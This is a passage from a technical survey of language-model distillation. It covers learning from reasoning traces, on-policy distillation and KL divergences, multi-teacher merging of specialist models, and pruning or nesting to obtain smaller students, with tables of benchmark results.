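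The student also learns to write its own reasoning traces, so it does more computation before it answers. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. The two models differ in other ways, so the extra reasoning probably explains only part of the gap.

Reasoning traces are therefore valuable to anyone who wants to copy a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists training on them among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation to extract the reasoning that the company hides from customers, and warns that such reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

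In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI measured how much the teacher's exact wording matters. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some the teacher's exact traces and others high-level summaries. Both groups went through supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, and the students with exact traces did better. O'Shei gives no scores for the students, so the size of the advantage is unclear. His only figures are for attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

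OpenAI has an interest in this result because it supports its decision to hide traces. The result is still easy to believe, because a summary leaves out most of the steps the student would otherwise practise. It also means that a developer training its own small model on full traces has an advantage over an outsider who sees only summaries, even if both use only text.

### When the traces are too hard for the student

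A student does not always learn more from a better trace. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on answers to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long traces from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. Another was between answers from a Qwen teacher with 72 billion parameters and answers from one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

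| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while larger ones learned more from long traces. The Llama students showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. It is related to the broader capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a much stronger teacher.

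The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the larger teacher, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student did only 0.8 points worse with it. One more correct answer on the 30 AIME problems would raise the five-test average by almost as much.

Size may not be the underlying cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap on long traces than the general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the subject knowledge to follow the reasoning. The amount of data probably matters too. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9 on MATH-500 after training on long traces, but it had over a hundred times as many examples. It might have done even better with short solutions, since DeepSeek did not train a version on them for comparison.

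The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than when trained on either kind of text alone.

### Fitting the text to the student

Yan and colleagues tried to correct both the mismatch between teacher and student and the losses from sampling. Their student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with a different tokenizer. They tested each correction separately on mathematics.

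| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at temperature 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, selected by divergence | 83.3 | 74.2 |
| 50,000 at 1.0, selected by divergence | 85.0 | 79.2 |

Temperature here applies to the teacher as it writes. At 0.6, the teacher in the tea example would write "cup" 74% of the time and "shoe" less than 0.1% of the time, so its answers are more uniform and easier to learn. At 1.0, its answers cover more of the distribution. A student trained on the easier answers first and the more varied ones afterwards scored 2.1 points higher on AIME 2024 and 2.4 points higher on AIME 2025 than a student trained on the same number of varied answers alone.

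Selection by divergence favours answers with many sentences to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the student does. Fine-tuning on these answers raises the student's probability for those sentences, bringing it closer to the teacher's. Besides the text, the developer needs the probability the teacher gave to each token it wrote. Some commercial services provide these probabilities, and a developer using its own teacher always has them.

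This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that their small students learned best from text close to what they would have written themselves. But the students were very different. The Qwen3 model was newer and much stronger before training, so it could probably learn from text that the older small models could not. A student may be unable to learn from text that is too unfamiliar, but it also learns little from text it would have written anyway.

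To reduce exposure bias, Yan and colleagues had the trained student answer the prompts it was trained on. The longer the teacher's original answer, the more often the student's answer was over one and a half times as long. They cut these overlong answers off at a random point, had the teacher finish them, and trained the student on about 7,700 of the results, along with 20,000 ordinary examples. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose only from 74.2 to 74.8, and its score on AIME 2024 did not change. When they trained it on just the teacher's part of each answer, both scores fell.

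The finished model, DASD-4B-Thinking, trained on 448,000 examples and scored 88.5 on AIME 2024, above R1 and all six of DeepSeek's students. Much of that year's progress came from better starting models and better teachers, so the separate tests show more fairly what the corrections contributed. In those tests, the temperature schedule and the selection each added a few points, and the mixed answers added almost nothing.

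## How does a student learn from its own attempts, scored by the teacher?

A student trained only on the teacher's text is unprepared for its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the text and the teacher score it.

The idea is older than today's language models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point to DAgger, a 2011 method for training a program to imitate an expert. If the imitator errs at a small rate ε on the expert's path, one early error can spoil every later step. Its total error over *T* steps can therefore grow in proportion to εT², so doubling the length can quadruple the error. DAgger trains the imitator on the expert's choices in the states the imitator itself reaches. The total error then grows more slowly with length, as long as the expert can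 recover from the imitator's mistakes.

### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 write-up from an American AI company, describes a simple version of the procedure:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts. The software records the probability *q* that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes the probability *p* that it would have given to each of those tokens at that point.
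3. The software gives each token a score of ln *p* − ln *q*, which is positive if the token is more likely under the teacher than under the student.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

This method is efficient because the teacher only scores the student's text and doesn't generate its own. A model has to generate text one token at a time, but it can process existing text at all positions in parallel. The teacher can score unfinished answers, and the method doesn't require known correct answers.

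Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the student writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, total 108". The right answer is 102. The table shows invented probabilities for four of the tokens, treating each number as one token.

| Token | Student, q | Teacher, p | Score, ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 0.002 | −5.01 |
| total | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.37 |
| 108 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

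Nearly all of the penalty falls on "48", where the student went wrong. "Total" gets a small penalty because the teacher would sometimes have stopped there to correct the mistake. "108" gets a slightly positive score even though it is the wrong answer, since 60 and 48 do add up to 108.

Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, overlooking that the ice would melt. The scores from a 235-billion-parameter teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong answer at the end.

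Reinforcement learning would give the whole attempt one low reward, making "60" less likely along with "48". The two would separate only over many attempts, as correct answers containing "60" earned high rewards. Thinking Machines Lab compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches, and on-policy distillation is like having someone grade every move you make.

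The score measures only how likely the teacher would be to write the token. If the teacher were also likely to write that 7 × 6 is 48, "48" would get no penalty.

### Forward and reverse KL

The negative of these scores, averaged over the tokens the student writes, is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's own probability. Minimizing reverse KL and minimizing forward KL lead to different results unless the student can match the teacher exactly.

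Suppose a teacher is asked to name a large American city. It answers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, but 1% of the time it mixes the two names, as in "New Angeles". The student is too limited to take its first word into account when it chooses the second.

| | New York | Los Angeles | New Angeles | Los York | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 | | |
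| Student that covers both cities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Student that picks one | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 3.87 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favours the student that covers both cities, even though half of its answers are cities that don't exist, because it heavily penalises the other student for almost never writing "Los Angeles". Reverse KL favours the student that picks one city, because nearly everything that student writes is something the teacher would also write. Song and Zheng illustrate the same contrast by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Forward KL stretches the curve across both peaks and the valley between them, while reverse KL places it over one peak.

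A real language model does use its first word when choosing later ones, but a small model may similarly fail to capture subtler connections between words. Reverse KL then makes sense if one good answer is enough, though it makes the answers less varied.

### Three ways to compute the loss

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, write the loss as the reverse KL summed over the positions in an answer, averaged over the prompts and the student's answers:

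L = average of Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) )

Developers compute the term at each position in one of three ways. The full-vocabulary version adds up the contributions of every token in the vocabulary. In the tea example, the student's probabilities were 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 and the teacher's were 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, so the total is 0.52.

The sampled-token version uses only the token the student wrote, as in the four steps above. It gives −0.41 if the student wrote "cup" or "mug", 0.80 for "bowl" and 3.00 for "shoe". These values also average 0.52 when weighted by how often the student writes each word, but any single value can be far from that average.

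The top-*k* version compares the models on a short list of tokens, often those most likely under the student. This takes less compute than comparing them on the full vocabulary and is less noisy than using a single token, but it ignores differences outside the list.

The gradient of the full reverse KL with respect to the student's logit for token *j* is

∂L/∂zⱼ = qⱼ · ( ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p) )

For "shoe", this is 0.20 × (3.00 − 0.52) = 0.50, compared with 0.19 for forward KL. Reverse KL therefore pushes harder against tokens that the student is likely to write but the teacher is not.

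But the factor qⱼ also makes the gradient tiny for any token that the student almost never writes. If the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.001, the gradient for that token is −0.6 under forward KL but only about −0.01 under reverse KL. Using the full vocabulary doesn't help, because the factor comes from the divergence itself. Thinking Machines Lab describes fine-tuning on text as the way to add new tokens to those a student might write, and reverse KL as a way to choose among the tokens it might already write. This is a good reason to fine-tune on the teacher's text first.

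### Generalized Knowledge Distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), the method that most later work builds on. Its two settings are the fraction of the training text that the student writes and the divergence used to compare the models. A fraction of 0 gives ordinary distillation on fixed text, and 1 gives fully on-policy distillation.

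Before GKD, ImitKD (2020) mixed student text with a fixed dataset. MiniLLM, a similar method developed at the same time as GKD, applied reverse KL to whole answers. It also accounted for how each token changes the text that follows, which made training noisier. GKD leaves this effect out of its gradient by treating the student's text as fixed.

Agarwal and colleagues used T5 models, an older Google family, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77, 250 and 800 million parameters. On average, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school mathematics. The smallest student, trained on-policy on 5% of the summarisation articles without their human-written summaries, outperformed ordinary distillation on the full dataset.

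The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL worked much better than forward KL for general instruction following, forward KL did well on mathematics, and blends of the two did best on translation. Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with a reward for factual consistency. The student's summaries became more consistent with the source articles than the teacher's, which shows that a student can surpass its teacher if it has a second source of feedback.

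### Qwen3: from large models to small ones

Alibaba used on-policy distillation to train most of its Qwen3 model family. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the largest models went through four stages of post-training, two of which used reinforcement learning. Six smaller models skipped these stages and learned from a larger model in the family instead. Five of them have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the sixth has 30 billion but uses only 3 billion for each token.

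The smaller Qwen3 models were first trained on text from the teachers, with and without reasoning traces. They then generated their own answers in both styles, and training brought their logits closer to those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimising a KL divergence. The Qwen3 report doesn't specify the direction of the divergence.

Alibaba compared this second phase with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter student. Both runs started from the same model, already trained on teacher text, and used only mathematics and code prompts.

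| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. Its 1,800 hours presumably exclude the training of the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

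Alibaba also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME problems that it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. This is weak evidence, because each year has only 30 problems and each increase is a single extra problem. The differences in average scores are much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Alibaba later used the same two phases for its smaller vision models, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

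### How Thinking Machines counted its savings

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce Alibaba's result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company reports that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more teacher text. The table gives the extra computation needed to go from 60% to 70%, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

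| Method | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher text (projected) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The ninefold saving applies only if the teacher's text already exists. It compares 15 units of compute for training the student with a combined 1.66 units for distillation. Including the compute needed to write the text raises the 15 units to 49 and the saving to about thirtyfold. Thinking Machines Lab also reports an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, because scoring text runs efficiently in parallel. That is roughly the ratio you get by leaving out the teacher's scoring.

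All of these savings depend on Thinking Machines Lab's estimate that the student would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. The lab extrapolated this from the first 400,000 prompts and did not carry out the full training run. The savings also leave out the 12.3 units that both methods use on those first 400,000 prompts. Including them reduces the ninefold saving to about 3.4-fold and the thirtyfold saving to about 4.4-fold.

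Thinking Machines Lab used the finished Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B. The lab counted the computation as if it had used the larger model, so its compute estimate is conservative. But because the teacher was no larger than the student, the experiment provides no evidence about transferring ability from a large model to a small one.

In another test, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched the trained model in under 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy the final one. Reinforcement learning still had to do that search once to produce the teacher.

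Distillation from a model's earlier version can also restore abilities that later training damaged. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised that score to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

### Merging specialists in 2026

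In 2026, several developers adopted on-policy distillation, mainly to merge specialist models, usually the same size as the student, into one model. They train the specialists separately because reinforcement learning on one skill tends to weaken skills learned in earlier stages. During distillation, each prompt goes to the specialist in its subject. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, named this method multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

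DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten teachers and a loss that sums the reverse KL against each teacher, weighted by that teacher's importance. Hugging Face reports that the teachers for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, are earlier versions of the model, and that distillation recovers abilities that weakened during later training. NVIDIA reorganised its post-training around the method in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where more than ten specialists taught one student.

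*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's next family, in which the larger model, Super, had a multi-teacher distillation stage and its smaller sibling, Lightning, did not. Super's teachers branched off from the same model that served as their student. The word "distillation" can therefore mislead readers who expect it to mean training a small model from a large one.

Distillation can also merge several models into a smaller one. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), five teachers of 4 billion parameters each train one student of 0.8 billion to read documents. But when a 2026 report mentions on-policy distillation without naming a larger teacher, the term more likely refers to merging specialists.

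The developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. *Motif 3* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describe two more models made from specialists.

| Model | Specialist teachers | What the loss compares at each position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Full vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | Seven | Only the token the student wrote |
| OvisOCR3 | Five | The student's top *k* tokens |
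| Micius-Flash | Four | The teacher's top 32 tokens, plus one entry for all the rest |

DeepSeek uses the full vocabulary because single tokens give noisy gradients and often make training unstable. Saving complete distributions from so many teachers would take too much space, so it saves the output of each teacher's last layer, a much shorter list of numbers, and recomputes the logits from it during training. Motif 3's developers could also have used the full vocabulary but chose not to.

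Li, Zuo and colleagues compared these options directly on mathematics and found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as scoring the student's top 4, 16 or 64 tokens. Only the top 1 was clearly worse. It always scores the student's most likely token, while sampling also covers other likely tokens over time. OvisOCR3 got better results with top *k* than with the sampled token, and its developers suggest that a very small student benefits from having several alternatives scored. Scoring the full vocabulary is probably the safest choice for a developer with the computing resources, but the evidence doesn't show that every developer needs it.

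### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and the 7-billion one as the teacher. The teacher scores far higher, but the student did not improve. When the same student was taught by JustRL-1.5B, which is the 1.5-billion-parameter model after extra reinforcement learning, it closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher, even though JustRL-1.5B scores slightly lower than the 7-billion model.

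They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. It lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to about the same level when the 7-billion-parameter model was the teacher, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the teacher's choice of tokens, whether or not this raises the student's score.

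Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher helps only if it has learned something the student has not. The two DeepSeek models had trained on the same data with the same recipe, so their predictions on the student's text were much the same. This matters for model families, whose members often share data and methods. The finding is consistent with Alibaba's results, because the Qwen3 teachers had gone through reinforcement learning that their students had not.

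The teacher's way of reasoning also has to be close enough to the student's. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the student's 16 most likely tokens were also among the teacher's. In successful runs, the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in failed runs it barely moved. Of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores, the one with more initial overlap produced the better student.

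*MOPD* (2026) reports a similar failure in a larger model, which shows that a larger sibling can be a worse teacher than a specialist of the student's own size. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 51.5 on AIME 2025 when its mathematics teacher was a specialist from its own line. With the stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher, it scored 45.6 using the sampled token, and training with top *k* collapsed to 0.9.

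Training on the teacher's text first can narrow the gap. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 answers from a 4-billion-parameter teacher before starting on-policy distillation. That student performed much better than one that went straight to on-policy distillation. It also had more training, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven, but the result fits Alibaba's choice of two phases.

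A student can also be too weak for its own text to be useful. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the student restates a mathematics question and stops, leaving the teacher little to correct. On a programming test, the student scored 26.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 22.9 after on-policy distillation. The paper proposes training the student on an intermediate target, which gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability and moves towards the teacher's distribution during training. With this target, the student scored 29.0.

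NVIDIA limits the size of the corrections instead. In the second round of training for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the target for each token is 20% of the teacher's probability plus 80% of the student's, so no token can score below ln 0.8, or −0.22. In the multiplication example, the penalty for "48" would shrink from −5.01 to −0.22.

Long answers cause problems even with a suitable teacher. When Li, Zuo and colleagues varied the maximum answer length, students did best at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 the instability started at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning. They also had the teacher take over unfinished answers from the student. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. By then the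 text was so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher could rarely turn it into a correct answer.

These experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the limits may be different for frontier models. DeepSeek built its training system to run on-policy distillation on sequences of up to a million tokens. Its specialist teachers and the student share an origin, so the student's text may stay similar to the teachers' own for longer.

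## Where do the smaller model's starting weights come from?

The developer can set the student's starting weights at random, cut them out of the larger model, nest the small model inside the large one so that both use the same weights, or train two separate models at the same time. The choice affects how much training the student needs, what shape it can have and when the developer can release it. It also determines whether the student shares weights with its teacher, which affects how easily hidden traits pass between them.

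### Random starting weights

Pre-training normally starts from random weights, and developers often train every model in a family this way. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3.1, whose three sizes Meta trained separately. With a random start, the developer can give the student any number of layers and any internal design.

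Random starting weights require a long training run. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) compared two starting points for a student of about 8 billion parameters, using NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B as the larger model. After 1.8 billion tokens, the student's KL divergence from the larger model had fallen from 12.27 to 2.34 with random starting weights, and from 6.33 to 0.37 with weights cut from the larger model. A full pre-training run is over a thousand times longer, so the gap would narrow with more training.

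A small model can also be pre-trained without a teacher and learn from one only in post-training. DeepSeek's R1 students were trained this way, starting from weights unrelated to R1.

### Cutting weights out of the larger model

Mistral built its Ministral 3 family by pruning Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then to 8 billion and then to 3 billion, with distillation after each cut (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, *Ministral 3*, 2026).

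A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of several thousand neurons, which processes each token separately. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden size. Engineers can remove layers, heads or neurons, or shorten the list.

Mistral runs the model on a large batch of text, scores its layers and neurons, and keeps those with the highest scores. A layer's score is the size of its output divided by the size of its input, averaged over the text. A neuron's score is the average absolute value of its activation.

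Shortening the list is harder, because every layer reads from it and writes to it. Mistral uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to rotate the list so that most of the variation falls in the first entries. It then drops the other entries. All layers need the same rotation, or they could no longer read each other's output. Mistral does not remove any attention heads, so all three sizes have 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

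| | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Neurons per layer | 16,384 | 14,336 | 9,216 |
| Feed-forward weights (calculated) | 10.1 billion | 6.0 billion | 2.2 billion |

Each feed-forward neuron in the 14B model has 5,120 weights in each of three matrices, so removing one deletes 15,360 weights. Going from 14B to 8B removes 15% of the layers, 20% of the hidden size and 12.5% of the neurons per layer. Together, these cuts remove 40% of the feed-forward weights.

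Pruning damages the model because training had adjusted the remaining weights to work with the removed ones. Mistral repairs the damage by training the pruned model to match the next-token distribution of Mistral Small 3.1. It uses forward KL alone, which worked better than mixing in the ordinary next-token loss.

The first round of distillation uses passages of up to 16,384 tokens. Mistral then trains one copy of the resulting model on passages of up to 262,144 tokens to make the finished base model, and prunes another copy to get the starting weights for the next smaller model. The 24-billion-parameter model is the pre-training teacher for all three sizes.

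### What Mistral saved

Mistral trained the Ministral models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. That range excludes the text Mistral used to train the 24-billion-parameter model, and *Ministral 3* doesn't give a separate figure for each model size.

Token counts also leave out the computation needed to run the teacher. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two. Training the 3B student therefore takes about 18 billion operations per token, and running the teacher takes another 48 billion. If Mistral trained the student on 3 trillion tokens, the same computation could have trained it on about 11 trillion tokens without a teacher. Mistral also uses its data only once across the whole sequence of models, so it can't reuse the teacher's predictions for one size to train the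 next.

The scores below are for the base models, before post-training. MMLU covers academic subjects, TriviaQA factual recall, MATH competition problems, MBPP short programming tasks, and MathVista math problems with images.

| Test | Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
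| MBPP | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The 3B model keeps 87% of the original 24-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, but only 75% on TriviaQA and 45% on MathVista. All three smaller models beat the original on MATH, so they must have learned something that was not in the weights they inherited. One likely source is the teacher's post-training. Mistral found that using a post-trained Mistral Small as the teacher had a strong effect on mathematics and code, even during the student's pre-training.

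Mistral also tried a larger and stronger pre-training teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and got worse results. *Ministral 3* attributes this to the capacity gap. But the student presumably began as a piece of Mistral Small, so its predictions would have been closer to Mistral Small's from the start. That could also explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

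### Minitron and Llama 3.2

NVIDIA had worked out most of this recipe in 2024, in a family called Minitron. Muralidharan and colleagues cut Nemotron-4 15B to 8 and 4 billion parameters and trained each result on 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA's previous 8-billion-parameter model had taken 3.8 trillion, about 40 times as many. Compute for the whole family falls only 1.8-fold, because NVIDIA still has to train the largest model in full. In relative units, training all three sizes from scratch would take 4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1. Dividing the figures for the two smaller models by 40 brings the total to 4.5.

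They also tested whether pruning needs distillation. The table shows 4-billion-parameter models, all trained with the same amount of compute except the one in the second row. Running the teacher used part of that compute, so the distilled models were trained on less text. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU |
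|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Cut from 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Cut from 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Cut from 8B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Pruning accounts for most of the improvement on HellaSwag, but the pruned model still scored at about chance on MMLU without distillation. The comparison did not include a model that started from random weights and was trained with distillation. Sreenivas and colleagues later included one in a test on a different model, and found that starting from pruned weights was much better than starting from random weights even when both students were distilled from a teacher.

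The last row supports Mistral's choice to prune in stages, though the model in that row also benefited from the text NVIDIA had used to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The original 15-billion-parameter model was a better teacher for the final step than the 8-billion one, which also matches what Mistral did.

The choice of what to cut also affects the smaller model's accuracy and speed. Sreenivas and colleagues made two models of about 4.5 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, one by narrowing its layers and the other by removing 16 of its 32 layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the narrower model scored 41.2 and the shallower one 16.8, compared with 48.6 for the original. The shallower model ran 2.7 times as fast as the original and the narrower one 1.8 times, because layers have to run one after another.

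NVIDIA did not have Meta's training data for this project, and Llama was a poor teacher on NVIDIA's own text. NVIDIA solved this problem by fine-tuning Llama on about 100 billion tokens of that text before distillation. A developer pruning its own model can skip this step by using the original data.

Distillation does not always repair the damage from pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned the shallower model further, but the model kept only 49% of the original's score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence because the model differs in several ways from those in its controlled experiments. The result also depends heavily on what the developer does after distillation. NVIDIA's own post-training, which included fine-tuning on mathematics and code, brought the same pruned model to 71.1 on GSM8K, compared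 with 83.8 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

In the same year, Meta used pruning for two models small enough to run on phones. *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes cutting the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then training them on logits from both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Pre-training still used up to 9 trillion tokens, almost a hundred times the Minitron figure, according to a copy of the model card hosted by NVIDIA.

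### A small model inside a large one

Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 family for phones and other small devices, comes in two sizes, E4B and E2B. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, E4B contains E2B's parameters. The number in each name is how many billions of parameters need to be in fast memory. In total, E4B has 8 billion parameters and E2B has 5 billion.

The method comes from *MatFormer* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities. The neurons in each feed-forward block have a fixed order. The smallest model uses the first eighth of them, and larger models use the first quarter, the first half or all of them. Each training step runs and updates the weights of only one model size, picked at random. Every size includes the first eighth, so those neurons have to work both alone and with the rest.

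This training uses the ordinary loss and no teacher, so nesting alone is not distillation. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) describes how Google trained E2B and E4B together, and mentions distillation only for the part that processes images. It also explains how developers can build models of intermediate size by choosing from 8,192 to 16,384 neurons for each layer and skipping some layers.

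In the *MatFormer* experiments, a language model with 850 million parameters contained smaller models with as few as 582 million, and each had a lower loss than a separately trained model of its size. This is good evidence for the method, but the models were much smaller than Gemma 3n.

NVIDIA combines nesting with distillation. It starts from a finished model, ranks its parts by importance as in pruning, and trains all the nested sizes to match the original model's probabilities. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes a family made from a 12-billion-parameter model with 110 billion tokens. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 160 billion tokens to nest models of 23 and 12 billion parameters inside one of 30 billion. They report a 360-fold saving over pre-training from scratch and a 7-fold saving over earlier compression methods, not counting the training of the original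 model.

Sharing weights can harm the large model. When Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained on long passages and gave each size equal training time, the small models improved but the full-size one got worse, so they gave the larger sizes more.

### Training both models at the same time

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a fourth arrangement, called co-distillation, in which the student learns during the teacher's pre-training. The student was Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion.

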